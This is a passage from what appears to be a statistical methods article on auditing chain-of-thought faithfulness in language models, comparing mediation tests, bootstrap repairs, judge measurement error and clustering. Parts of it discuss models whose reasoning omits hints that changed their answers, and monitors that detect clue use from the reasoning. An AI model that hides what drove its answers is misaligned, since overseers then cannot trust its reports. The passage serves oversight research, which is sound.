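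The 90% figure could arise even if individual responses rarely mentioned the hint. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. An overseer who read a single response would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that occasional, random honesty would not produce a steady rise for one hint and a nearly flat line for another. But it would if each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the first hint and almost no chance of mentioning the second.

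Incompleteness is also a weaker excuse for omitting a hint than for most other omissions. A text can reasonably leave out thousands of minor influences, but these tests select cases in which the hint changed the answer.

METR offers better support for reading the chain of thought. It created 131 clues, some simple and some requiring several steps to decipher. In 21,272 cases where the clue was too hard for the model to use without written reasoning, METR found only three plausible ones in which the model neither wrote out the steps nor said it had used a clue. This supports the idea that models have to reveal more when they need written reasoning to reach an answer.

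METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without saying whether there had been a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. Even for the simplest clues, which the reasoning often did not acknowledge, it identified an average of 99% of the runs that used them. The reasoning was therefore informative about the model's behaviour, although it did not always describe that behaviour accurately.

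Two features of the experiment probably made detection easier. The runs with clues used problems the model could not otherwise solve, while the runs without clues used problems it could, so o3 may have detected signs of difficulty as well as of a clue. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues. Misbehaviour may also be rare in practice, and if only one run in 100 used a clue, a detector with these error rates would raise nearly four false alarms for every clue it caught.

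### What would count as a pass

Under the first three positions, a model passes when the audit finds a significant indirect effect, whether by the Sobel test, the joint significance test or a text swap.

The critics would not accept any of these results as proof of faithfulness, but they would use different tests instead. A hint-verbalization test requires the reasoning to acknowledge the hint in nearly all cases where the hint changed the answer. METR's approach requires only that a monitor can tell from the reasoning what the model was doing, even if the model lies about where it got the information. Barez and colleagues require the reasoning to be sound, causally relevant and complete.

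The model that writes a bad argument for B and then follows it would pass a text swap but fail a hint-verbalization test. The model that openly defers to the professor, whatever else it writes, would pass the hint-verbalization test but fail a text swap that keeps the hinted prompt fixed. Both would fail by the standard of Barez and colleagues, because the bad argument leaves out the professor and the open admission has no effect on the answer.

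## How far the tests' error rates depart from 5%, and whether the repairs work

A mediation test with a stated level of 5% doesn't always wrongly reject the null hypothesis 5% of the time. The Sobel and joint significance tests reject far too rarely at the double null, and some proposed repairs reject too often elsewhere.

### Error rates in simulated trials

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true links and so knows when a rejection is an error. The authors of *Inference in group sequential designs with causal mechanisms* ran 10,000 simulated trials for each combination of links, with up to 191 patients per arm. Their results when there was no indirect effect were:

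| True links | Sobel | Joint significance | Monte Carlo interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.12% |
| a = 0.14, b = 0 | 0.15% | 1.34% | 0.95% |
| a = 0.39, b = 0 | 2.01% | 4.95% | 4.72% |
| a = 0.59, b = 0 | 3.66% | 4.87% | 4.98% |
| a = 0, b = 0.14 | 0.88% | 3.63% | 3.04% |
| a = 0, b = 0.39 | 4.43% | 5.14% | 5.19% |
| a = 0, b = 0.59 | 5.04% | 5.25% | 5.35% |

With 10,000 trials, a test whose true error rate is 5% will usually show a rate between 4.6% and 5.4%.

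In the joint significance column, when one link is zero, the error rate is 5% multiplied by the power to detect the other. In these trials, the standard error of a was about 0.10, so an a of 0.14 was 1.4 standard errors from zero. A test detects such a link 28% of the time, and 5% of 28% is 1.4%, close to the simulated 1.34%. The standard error of b was about 0.05, which put a b of 0.14 2.7 standard errors from zero, so the error rate was higher.

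The Sobel test's error rate approaches 5% only when the real link is much stronger. Even when that link is 5.8 standard errors from zero, as when a = 0.59, the test rejects only if the estimate of the other link is at least about 2.08 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96.

In an audit, reasoning scores that vary widely between runs make the hint's effect on the reasoning (a) harder to estimate, but make the reasoning's effect on the answer (b) easier to estimate. When the researchers made the mediator 1.5 times as variable, the joint significance test's error rate fell from 1.34% to 0.82% when a was 0.14, but rose from 3.63% to 4.83% when b was 0.14.

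The trials also show a risk in stopping early. The researchers stopped a trial halfway if the total effect was already significant by a stricter cut-off. Tests of the direct effect, which used the ordinary cut-off, then rejected a true null in up to 7.5% of trials. Early stopping also reduced power. With links of 0.39 and 0.14, the joint significance test found the indirect effect 74% of the time when there was no direct effect, but 45% of the time when the direct effect was 0.39, because 80% of those trials stopped halfway. An auditor who stops as soon as the hint has clearly changed the answers could lose power in the same way.

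### The bias-corrected bootstrap

The bias-corrected bootstrap moves both ends of the percentile interval when the original estimate is not in the middle of the resampled products. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z, and let z₀ be the value for which Φ(z₀) equals the share of resampled products below the original estimate. The new percentiles are

lower: Φ(2z₀ − 1.96)

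upper: Φ(2z₀ + 1.96)

If half the products lie below the estimate, z₀ is zero and the percentiles stay at 2.5 and 97.5. In the worked example, with links 2.5 and 2.2 standard errors from zero, about 55% of simulated products fall below the estimate of 22 points. That makes z₀ about 0.13 and moves the percentiles to roughly 4.5 and 98.7. The interval shifts away from zero, so the auditor can reject the null with up to 4.5% of the products below zero, instead of 2.5%.

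Tibbe and Montoya (2022), in *Correcting the Bias Correction for the Bootstrap Confidence Interval in Mediation Analysis*, explain why the bias correction causes false findings. When the true indirect effect is zero, the estimated product is equally likely to be too high or too low, so there is no bias to correct. But the estimates of a and b in a sample are never exactly zero, and the products resampled around them are skewed. The correction treats this skew as bias and moves the interval away from zero. In their simulations, a test for bias was significant in about 71% of samples with no indirect effect.

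They ran 1,000 simulations per condition with 5,000 bootstrap samples in each. The rates below are for a = 0, arranged by how many standard errors b was from zero:

| b | Sample size | Standard errors from zero | Percentile | Bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.14 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.14 | 500 | 3.1 | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| 0.39 | 100 | 3.9 | 6.2% | 8.8% |
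| 0.59 | 100 | 5.9 | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.39 | 500 | 8.7 | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.59 | 500 | 13.2 | 4.8% | 5.2% |

In earlier simulations, the bias-corrected bootstrap rejected too often with samples smaller than about 500. From the table, sample size seems to matter mainly because it changes how large the real link is relative to its standard error. With a b of 0.14, a sample of 500 still gave an error rate of 8.6%. Drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't help, according to an earlier study that Tibbe and Montoya cite.

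Researchers liked the bias correction because it seemed to add power. To check this, Tibbe and Montoya compared it with a 91.2% percentile interval, whose nominal error rate of 8.8% matched the worst rate they had seen for the bias-corrected version. The bias-corrected version then had more power in only a few conditions, and by at most half a percentage point. The comparison somewhat favours the percentile interval, which can itself exceed its nominal error rate, but it gives an auditor little reason to prefer the correction.

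The BCa bootstrap includes the same shift and also adjusts for a standard error that changes with the size of the effect. It should therefore have a similar problem when applied to ab. Zaman and Srivastava's text swaps don't involve multiplying estimates, which is what skews ab, so the correction should be small unless a few questions dominate the average.

### Using the double-null cut-off everywhere

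The simplest repair is to use the halved Sobel cut-off of 0.98 in every audit, but that cut-off is correct only if both links are zero. The table below gives error rates calculated for large samples in which a is zero and b is some number of standard errors from zero. The last row is for a test described in the next subsection.

| Distance of b from zero, in standard errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
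|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Joint significance | 0.25% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Sobel with a cut-off of 0.98 | 5% | 10% | 21% | 28% | 31% | 32% |
| Adjusted joint significance, 1,000 runs | 5% | 10% | 17% | 21% | 17% | 6% |

With the halved cut-off, the error rate is already 10% when b is one standard error from zero, and an auditor can't reliably detect a link that weak.

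Permutation tests can have the same flaw. A permutation test shuffles the data to break a relationship, then checks whether the original result stands out from the shuffled ones. Kroehl, Lutz and Wagner (2020), in *Permutation-based methods for mediation analysis in studies with small sample sizes*, tried a shuffle that broke both links at once, which compared the estimated product with its distribution under the double null. When only a was zero, this produced false findings in up to 72% of simulations with 100 cases.

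With the halved Sobel cut-off, the error rate never exceeds about a third. The test based on the product of Za and Zb can have a much higher error rate because it doesn't divide the product by its standard error. At the double null, where a and b are both zero, the product is further than 2.18 from zero 5% of the time, so the test uses 2.18 as its cut-off. But if a is zero and b is 10 standard errors from zero, the product passes 2.18 whenever Za is more than about 0.22 from zero, which happens in 83% of audits.

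Kroehl and colleagues recommend a different version that also requires each link to be significant on its own, as the joint significance test does. With 100 cases and only one real link, its error rate was 1.4% to 6.3% in conditions where the first version's was 18% to 72%. In samples of 30, it was as high as 6.8%. It is therefore a reasonable choice for an audit with few questions, but it is still conservative when neither link is real.

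### Switching between two cut-offs

A less drastic repair uses the data to decide which cut-off applies. Zhang's adjusted joint significance test compares Za and Zb with a threshold of √n/log(n), where n is the sample size and log is the natural logarithm. If either is further from zero than the threshold, the auditor uses the ordinary joint significance p-value. If neither is, the auditor assumes the double null and squares the p-value, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1 when both links are zero. The adjusted Sobel test follows the same rule, with a cut-off of 1.96 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

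With 1,000 runs, the threshold is 4.6. If both links are weaker than that, a p-value below 0.224 counts as significant, because 0.224² = 0.05. Each link then needs to be only 1.22 standard errors from zero.

Zhang's simulations show error rates close to 5%, but they cover only the double null and cases where the real link is 0.5. With 1,000 runs, a link of 0.5 is about 16 standard errors from zero, so it easily passes the threshold. A link three standard errors from zero usually doesn't pass, and the test then treats it as zero and uses the lenient cut-off, which gives the 21% error rate in the table. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 26% for the adjusted Sobel test.

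More data does little to fix this. In the units of Zhang's simulations, the standard error of b is about 1/√n, so the rule treats b as zero unless its estimate exceeds roughly 1/log(n), which is 0.145 with 1,000 runs and 0.109 with 10,000. With 10,000 runs, a b of 0.09 is nine standard errors from zero, overwhelming evidence of a real link, yet the error rate is about 22%. Zhang proves that the error rate approaches 5% for any fixed nonzero link as the sample grows, but a weak link may require an enormous sample.

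The method in *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* also uses a threshold, but resamples the data instead of squaring a p-value. There are versions for the product of the links and for the joint significance test. The evidence on its error rate conflicts. Zhang found rates between 4.5% and 6.2%, again only at the double null or with a link of 0.5. Roy and colleagues found too many rejections in samples of 600, with links of both 0.1 and 0.5. They also found that the method's power fell as the links got stronger, whereas a test's power normally rises.

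Zhang's comparison of the adaptive bootstrap with the adjusted joint significance test is hard to interpret. With links of 0.15 and 500 cases, Zhang reports power of 89% for the bootstrap and 38% for the adjusted test. But with the amount of noise Zhang describes, the ordinary joint significance test should detect these links about 84% of the time, and the adjusted test can never reject less often than the ordinary one. The two methods may have been run on data with different amounts of noise.

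### Repairs that tolerate a weak link

Roy and colleagues' own method avoids having to decide which null applies. The auditor splits the runs randomly into K groups, computes a Sobel statistic for each group, and applies an ordinary t-test to those K statistics. Roy and colleagues suggest setting K to half the square root of the sample size, rounded down, so 200 runs would give seven groups of 28 or 29.

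This method should work even when the real link is weak. If a is zero, Za is equally likely to be positive or negative in each group, whatever b is, so the Sobel statistics scatter evenly around zero. In Roy and colleagues' simulations with links of 0.1, the method's error rate was closer to 5% than those of the Sobel test, the joint significance test and the adaptive bootstrap.

The drawback is that each group contains little data. Links that are 2.5 and 2.2 standard errors from zero in 200 runs are only about 0.9 and 0.8 standard errors from zero in a group of 28. The result also depends on how the runs are divided, so Roy and colleagues repeat the division 500 times and combine the p-values with a formula that allows for their dependence.

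They applied the method to a trial of the diabetes drug metformin with 82 participants, testing 14 possible pathways from the drug to inflammation. One pathway was significant at the 5% level with their method, and none were with the three other tests. This is weak evidence of greater power, because 14 tests with no real effects would produce 0.7 significant results on average. Kundu and colleagues extend the method to several mediators in sequence. Using data on 20,233 people, they tested whether body mass index and physical activity mediate the effect of family history on diabetes. Their p-value was lower than the joint significance test's for body mass index (0.0006 against 0.0024) but higher for physical activity (0.040 against 0.005).

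Another approach is to look for a similar test, meaning one that wrongly rejects the null exactly 5% of the time at every point of the composite null. Kees Jan van Garderen and Noud van Giersbergen proved in 2020 that no such test exists within a certain class. Miles and Chambaz slightly widened the class, found a similar test in it, and showed that it is the only one in the wider class. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen instead designed a test that is close to similar, by penalising departures from the 5% level.

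A simple rule has an error rate of exactly 5%. It divides the range of p-values into 20 equal bins (0 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10 and so on) and rejects the null if the p-values for a and b fall in the same bin. If a is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall in any bin, so it lands in the same bin as b's exactly 5% of the time, however strong b is. The rule requires only that the estimates are independent and the p-values are accurate.

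But this rule has the same odd behaviour as Miles and Chambaz's closed-form test. It rejects when the p-values are 0.97 and 0.98, but not when they are 0.04 and 0.06. Miles and Chambaz offer a second test, designed to minimise the average loss from errors over a range of plausible links, but it is approximate.

Tofighi (2020), in *Bootstrap Model-Based Constrained Optimization Tests of Indirect Effects*, proposes a more modest repair. It fits the regression model twice, once freely and once with ab forced to be zero, and compares how well the two versions fit the data. For a single mediator with normally distributed errors, this comparison is equivalent to the joint significance test, so it also rejects 0.25% of the time at the double null. This contradicts Tofighi's argument that in large samples the comparison follows the same known distribution whatever the true links are.

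Tofighi's bootstrap version does better. It simulates new data with the weaker link set to zero, so that ab is zero, and the stronger link kept at its estimated value. In large samples, this multiplies the joint significance p-value by the chance that the stronger link would again look at least as strong as the weaker one did. In the worked example, the p-value falls from 0.028 to about 0.017. By this calculation, the error rate at the double null rises to only about 0.6%, which is a small improvement, and the error rate when one link is real is at most about 5.5%, slightly above the intended 5%.

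### More runs instead of a repair

Most of these methods come from fields where data is expensive, but an auditor of language models can often collect more. In Zhang's simulations with both links at 0.15, the joint significance test detected the indirect effect 31% of the time with 200 cases, and the adjustment raised this to 51%. With 500 cases, the unadjusted test detected it 83% of the time. The extra data helped more than the adjustment, and did so without raising the error rate above 5% when one link is weak.

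For a single hypothesis, the ordinary joint significance test is therefore a sensible default. Its low error rate at the double null does no harm by itself, and an auditor worried about power can add runs. Adding runs helps less when the number of questions is the limit, because rerunning the same 40 questions gives little information about how the model would behave on others. In that case, the subsampling method or Tofighi's bootstrap is safer than a switching rule.

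### Testing hundreds of reasoning steps

An auditor may also want to know which steps in the reasoning carry the hint's influence. With 300 steps, a Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off for each from 5% to 0.017%, or one in 6,000. To reject for a given step, the joint significance test then needs both links to be almost 3.8 standard errors from zero. If neither link is real, it rejects with probability one in 6,000 squared, or one in 36 million. Conservatism is therefore a much larger problem here than in a single test.

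Geneticists deal with this by using the whole collection of hypotheses to estimate how common each form of the null is. *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing* compares several such methods. In the one called HDMT (high-dimensional mediation testing), let r be the estimated share of hypotheses with exactly one real link, s the share with none, and p the joint significance p-value. In its simplest form, the adjusted p-value is

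r·p + s·p²

Suppose 20% of the steps have one real link and 80% have none. A step with p = 0.05 then has an adjusted p-value of 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.012.

The correction controls the average error rate across all steps, but the rate still varies by kind of step. In this example, an adjusted p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.155. The error rate is therefore about 15.5% for steps with one strong link and 2.4% for steps with neither link, which averages to 5%. False findings would be concentrated among steps that the hint changes but that don't affect the answer, and steps that affect the answer but that the hint doesn't change.

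DACT, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead averages three p-values, one for each form of the null, weighting each by that form's estimated share of the hypotheses. The average has a known distribution only when one form accounts for nearly all the hypotheses. Otherwise the distribution must be estimated from the data, and the estimate may be inaccurate. A third method, JT-comp, avoids estimating the shares but relies on an approximation that works only when the samples are small and the links weak. In simulations with 100,000 hypotheses, split about equally among the three forms of the null, HDMT was the only one of six methods to keep its error rate at the intended level throughout.

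An audit has far fewer hypotheses. One common way to estimate the share of true nulls is to double the fraction of p-values above 0.5. With n independent tests, the standard error of that estimate can be as large as 1/√n, which is about 0.3 percentage points for 100,000 tests, 6 points for 300 and 22 points for 20.

Zhang tested JT-comp and DACT with only 10 to 20 mediators, and both performed poorly. JT-comp had a 17% to 27% chance of producing any false finding in the whole set, compared with a target of 5%. DACT stayed within 5% but sometimes had very little power. With 10 mediators and 500 cases, it detected 2.5% of the real effects, while the joint significance test with a Bonferroni correction detected 18%. Zhang left out HDMT because it is designed for very large numbers of hypotheses.

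Correlation between reasoning steps is a more basic obstacle than having too few of them. None of the six methods in *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing* works when the mediators are correlated, and the paper's own data analysis used 228,088 sites on the genome selected to be at most weakly correlated. Reasoning steps are strongly related because the model writes each one after reading all the earlier ones. If an early step affects both a later step and the answer, a regression that examines only the later step can attribute the early step's influence to the later one.

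HDMT is better suited to an audit of several hundred questions, each run many times under both prompts, with one test per question, because the results for different questions are close to independent. The auditor should still compare the HDMT results with the Bonferroni results, since the simulations in which HDMT did well used many more hypotheses.

An auditor who only wants a shortlist of steps to examine by hand doesn't need a correction. The simplest form of HDMT ranks the hypotheses in the same order as the joint significance test and changes only the cut-off.

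Kundu and colleagues' method is the closest fit for successive steps in one text. It includes the mediators together in the regressions, in order, and divides the total effect into a direct effect and one indirect effect per mediator. An early step's indirect effect includes any influence it has through later steps, because separating those routes requires an assumption that rarely holds. In simulations with three mediators and 2,000 cases, the method's error rate stayed near 5% under every form of the null, but the simulations only included links that were either zero or strong.

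Splitting the data as Roy and colleagues suggest leaves about 2√n runs in each subset, and each subset needs more runs than there are steps in the regression. With 300 steps, the auditor would need more than 22,500 runs just to fit the model, and many more to fit it well. Grouping similar sentences reduces the number of runs needed. Macar and colleagues used 16 groups in their study of job applicants. With 16 groups as mediators and 2,000 runs, each subset would contain about 90 runs, which is enough to fit the regression.

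## Which regression assumptions fail when the mediator is text

The simulations behind these error rates used data that fit the regression model. Real reasoning text may not fit it, and the estimate of b can then be biased. Collecting more runs narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias.

### No hidden common cause

To estimate b, the auditor compares runs whose reasoning happened to differ, as if an experimenter had assigned the reasoning at random. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, call the assumption behind this sequential ignorability. Write X for the hint, W for the background facts about a case, and ⊥ for "is independent of". For all values x, x′ and m, the assumption is:

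{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X, given W

Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x), given X = x and W

The first line means that the treatment is as good as random among cases with the same background. The second means that the mediator is as good as random among cases that also have the same treatment.

Imai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The mediator was the students' concern for public order, and the outcome was their tolerance of the rally. The researchers could randomise the newscast but not that concern. Conservative students may worry more about public order and, in some cases, have more sympathy for the Klan, so ideology could affect both mediator and outcome. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes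 that even a randomised experiment cannot enforce the second part of the assumption.

With a language model, the sampling software comes close to enforcing this assumption, because it draws each token at random from a distribution that depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The model's stored internal states add no hidden influence, because the model computes them from the same prompt and tokens. Across repeated runs of one question under one prompt, the full text is therefore a random draw.

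The guarantee covers only the full text, but the regression uses a score. Suppose the score is the share of sentences that favour B, and some texts contain an arithmetic slip that leads the model both to write more such sentences and to choose B. The estimate of b is then too high, because the slip is a common cause of the score and the answer. If the hint makes slips more likely, the indirect effect through the score is not identifiable without a further assumption, even when the slips are measured, as Imai and colleagues point out. The auditor can conclude that something in the text affected the answer, but not that the scored feature did.

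### Comparing different questions

The assumption fails more badly when the auditor pools runs from different questions. Suppose the model tends to answer B on half the questions, choosing it 70% of the time on those and 30% of the time on the others. Suppose also that the text has no effect on the answer, so b is zero, but reflects the same tendency, so that its average score is 0.4 higher on the first half. Scores on any one question have a standard deviation of 0.2.

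Each question's average score is then 0.2 above or below the overall average, and so is its probability of B, so their covariance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The variance of the score is 0.04 between questions plus 0.04 within them, which makes the estimated b 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. If the hint raises every score by 0.2, the auditor will report an indirect effect of 10 percentage points when the true effect is zero, and with enough runs every test will reject the null.

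The error can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose the auditor scores reasoning by its length and records whether the answer is correct. Hard questions tend to have both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so longer reasoning will seem to reduce accuracy even if it raises accuracy on every question.

The remedy is to give each combination of question and prompt its own intercept in the regression, so that b is estimated only from runs of the same question under the same prompt. One intercept per question is not enough, because the hint may have both a larger direct effect and a larger effect on the reasoning for some questions than for others. The estimate of b would then include part of that direct effect.

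### Summaries and reasoning without words

Separate intercepts don't help an auditor who sees only a summary of the reasoning, as with the recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The model answers from the full text, which is a common cause of the summary and the answer. If the summary leaves out the steps that mattered, b will be too small and the direct effect too large. If it makes the reasoning seem more committed to the final answer than it was, b will be too large. The auditor can't tell which has happened without the original text.

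Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without any text. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) study two such designs in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. Coconut feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input instead of picking a token. CODI trains the model to align its internal states with those of a model that writes out its steps. Neither leaves any text for an auditor to score or swap, so Li and colleagues treated the states themselves as mediators and replaced them with zeros one at a time. For several of the models, this changed the answer on roughly 10% to 20% of GSM8K problems, but usually on fewer than 10% of commonsense questions.

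A model might also write some text and pass on some continuous states. If those states had randomness of their own, they could influence both the text and the answer, so b would be biased even when estimated from repeated runs of one question. If they had none, the runs would still be comparable, but any reasoning done in the states would count towards the direct effect.

### Text that varies under the same prompt

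Sequential ignorability also requires every value of the mediator to have a nonzero probability under each treatment. Greedy decoding violates this requirement because it produces only one text for each prompt.

Suppose the score is 0.2 under the plain prompt and 0.7 under the hinted one, and the probability of B rises from 20% to 60%. A direct effect of 40 points with b = 0 fits these numbers, and so does b = 0.8 with no direct effect. Adding questions makes the score vary, but only between questions, where difficulty and prior knowledge affect both the text and the answer. Software will still report an estimate of b, possibly with a small standard error, so the auditor may not notice the problem.

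Zaman and Srivastava used greedy decoding for their main experiments, but their text swaps avoid this problem because they create the missing combinations of prompt and text. An auditor who relies on regression has to sample, preferably at the temperature people use in practice. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering it to reduce noise. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes exactly 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

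Even with sampling, the text may vary too little to estimate b precisely. The standard error of b is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the score, so if the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the auditor needs 16 times as many runs for the same precision. Raising the temperature would add variation, but it would also change the behaviour under study.

The scores under the two prompts should also overlap. If they never exceed 0.4 without the hint and never fall below 0.6 with it, the auditor has no runs in which the model answers the plain prompt after reasoning that scores as it would with the hint. The regression estimates those missing answers by extending a straight line, whereas a text swap produces them by inserting reasoning that may be improbable under the prompt.

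### Scores from an imperfect judge

Auditors usually get the score from another language model acting as a judge, and the judge's mistakes introduce measurement error in the mediator. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that researchers have paid much less attention to this kind of error than to hidden common causes.

Suppose the judge's score equals the true score plus random error. The estimate of b then shrinks by the attenuation factor, which *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* defines as

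λ = variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of error)

With the hint in the regression, the relevant variance is the one among runs with the same prompt. The estimate of a is still right on average, because random errors cancel out in each group, and so is the total effect. Whatever the indirect effect loses, the direct effect therefore gains:

estimated b = λb

estimated c′ = c′ + (1 − λ)ab

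In the first made-up example, a and b were both 0.5, the indirect effect was 25 points and the direct effect was 15. If the true score and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 0.2, λ is 0.5, and the auditor will estimate an indirect effect of 12.5 points and a direct effect of 27.5. If the hint had acted only through the reasoning, the auditor would still find a direct effect of 12.5 points.

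More data makes this false direct effect easier to detect. Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023), in *The trouble with triples*, simulated genetic data with measurement error in which the mediator carried the whole effect. With 200 cases, their method selected full mediation, the correct model, 41% of the time and partial mediation 39% of the time. With 5,000 cases, it selected partial mediation up to 88% of the time.

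In simulations, *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* found that error in the cause made the indirect effect look too large, while error in the mediator made it look too small. An auditor knows exactly which runs had the hint, so only error in the mediator arises. Random error in the score shrinks b to λb, which is zero when b is, so it doesn't raise the type I error rate for the indirect effect, but it does reduce power. With λ at 0.5, a second link that would have been 2.2 standard errors from zero is only about 1.6 from zero.

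Correcting for differences between questions makes attenuation worse. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across all runs but 0.2 within a question, the same judge has a λ of 0.8 in the pooled regression and 0.5 in the regression with a separate intercept for each question. The pooled estimate is still worse, because its bias can produce an indirect effect when there is none.

### Yes-or-no judgements

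Misclassification does even more damage, because it shrinks both links. Suppose the judge decides only whether a text argues for B, and is right 80% of the time for both kinds of text. The hint raises the share of texts that really argue for B from 20% to 70%. The model answers B after 90% of those texts and 10% of the others, whichever prompt it has. The hint therefore has an indirect effect of 40 points and no direct effect. Sorting the runs by the judge's verdict gives these rates of answering B:

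| | Judge says text argues for B | Judge says it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50% | 15% |
| Hinted prompt | 82% | 39% |

The hint seems to add 32 points in the first column and 25 in the second, even though the reasoning is supposedly the same within each column. This happens because the judge's verdicts are wrong at different rates under the two prompts. Without the hint, only half of the texts the judge labels as arguing for B really do, compared with 90% with the hint. The auditor would estimate an indirect effect of 11 to 13 points and a direct effect of 27 to 29.

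Real judges can be much less accurate. Of the texts that Zaman and Srivastava's judge flagged as acknowledging the hint, 36% actually did, compared with 13% of the texts it did not flag. The difference between these rates is 23 percentage points, so a regression of the answer on that judge's verdict would recover only about 23% of the true effect of acknowledging the hint.

These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent of the hint and the answer. A judge that sees the final answer may read the text as supporting it, which inflates b, and a judge that sees the hint may look for its influence, which inflates a. Type I errors then become more likely. The auditor should therefore give the judge only the reasoning, truncated before the model states its conclusion.

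The auditor can estimate λ by having each text scored twice. If the errors are independent, λ is the correlation between the two scores among runs of the same question and prompt. Dividing the estimated b by λ corrects its size. Averaging several scores per text raises λ, from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example with four scores. But a judge that makes the same mistake every time will produce highly correlated scores that are still wrong, so the auditor also needs to check some scores by hand.

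### Answers near 0% or 100%

A linear regression assumes that a given change in the reasoning shifts the probability of B by the same number of percentage points, whatever that probability was to begin with. This can't be true close to 0% or 100%.

Suppose the hint has a direct effect that adds 2 to the log-odds of B (the logarithm of the probability of B divided by the probability of not-B), and the hinted reasoning adds another 2. Neither depends on the other. If the model answers B half the time without the hint, the four combinations are:

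| | Plain reasoning | Hinted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50% | 88% |
| Hinted prompt | 88% | 98% |

The indirect effect is 38 points under the plain prompt and 10 under the hinted one. Here the interaction comes entirely from the ceiling at 100%. If the model had started at 2%, the indirect effect would have been 10 points under the plain prompt and 38 under the hinted one.

A ceiling effect can also hide the reasoning's effect on the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, DeepSeek-R1's ordinary lists almost always included the expected item. A regression on those lists alone would find almost no relationship between the reasoning and the answer, even though inserting a reason to leave the item out had a large effect.

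Logistic regression keeps predicted probabilities between 0% and 100%, but, as *Sensitivity analysis for mistakenly adjusting for mediators in estimating total effect* shows, adding a variable to it can change the estimated effect of the cause even if the cause does not affect that variable. Suppose that, with or without the hint, half of a model's texts raise the log-odds of B by 2 and half lower them by 2. The hint directly adds 2. The overall rate of B rises from 50% to 74%, a change of 1.05 in the log-odds, but with the text in the regression, the estimated effect of the hint is 2. An auditor who calculated the indirect effect as total minus direct would get −0.95, although the true indirect effect is zero.

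Testing the two links separately avoids this mistake, because a is still zero. The harder task is to turn the links into a number of points. Kundu and colleagues give a simple formula for logistic regression that works when the outcome is rare, as in their diabetes data, where about 2% of people developed the disease. A hinted answer is usually far more common than that. Imai and colleagues offer a more general method. Applied to an audit, it has three steps:

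1. Fit a model that predicts the answer from the prompt, the score and their interaction.
2. Keep the prompt fixed and predict the probability of B for every score from the plain runs, then for every score from the hinted runs.
3. Subtract the first average from the second.

They tested a version that replaces the fitted model with simple averages for each value of the mediator. Its nominal 95% intervals for the effect with the treatment absent contained the true value 82% of the time with 50 cases and 92% with 500.

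### A hundred samples on each of 50 questions

Standard errors also depend on the number of independent observations, and 100 answers to one question are not 100 independent observations of how the model behaves on questions in general. Miller points out that pooling repeated answers as independent gives invalid standard errors.

Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between questions. With m runs per question, the variance of an average is larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor called the design effect:

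design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The experiment with inserted reasons used 50 requests and ran each 100 times. With the plausible reason, DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected item 43.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 34 points across requests. The correlation between runs of the same request, ρ, is therefore about 0.465, and the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.465 = 47, so the 5,000 runs give about as much information as 106 independent ones. Treating the runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of the correct 4.8. The researchers avoided this mistake by calculating one difference per request and testing those differences.

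Ignoring the design effect makes every test reject too often. The table shows the error rates at a nominal level of 5%, with 100 runs on each of 50 questions, assuming the same design effect for both links.

| ρ | Design effect | Test of one link, or paired test | Joint significance, double null | Sobel, double null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 16% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
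| 0.05 | 6 | 42% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 55% | 31% | 24% |
| 0.465 | 47 | 78% | 60% | 57% |

At a ρ of only 0.05, the two tests known for rejecting too rarely reject far too often.

Pairing removes differences between questions in how often the model answers B, but the hint's effect can still vary from question to question. Suppose the indirect effect averages zero across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the results of single text swaps on the same question have a standard deviation of 30 points. Then ρ for the paired differences is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, and an auditor who treats 5,000 swaps as independent will find a significant effect 55% of the time.

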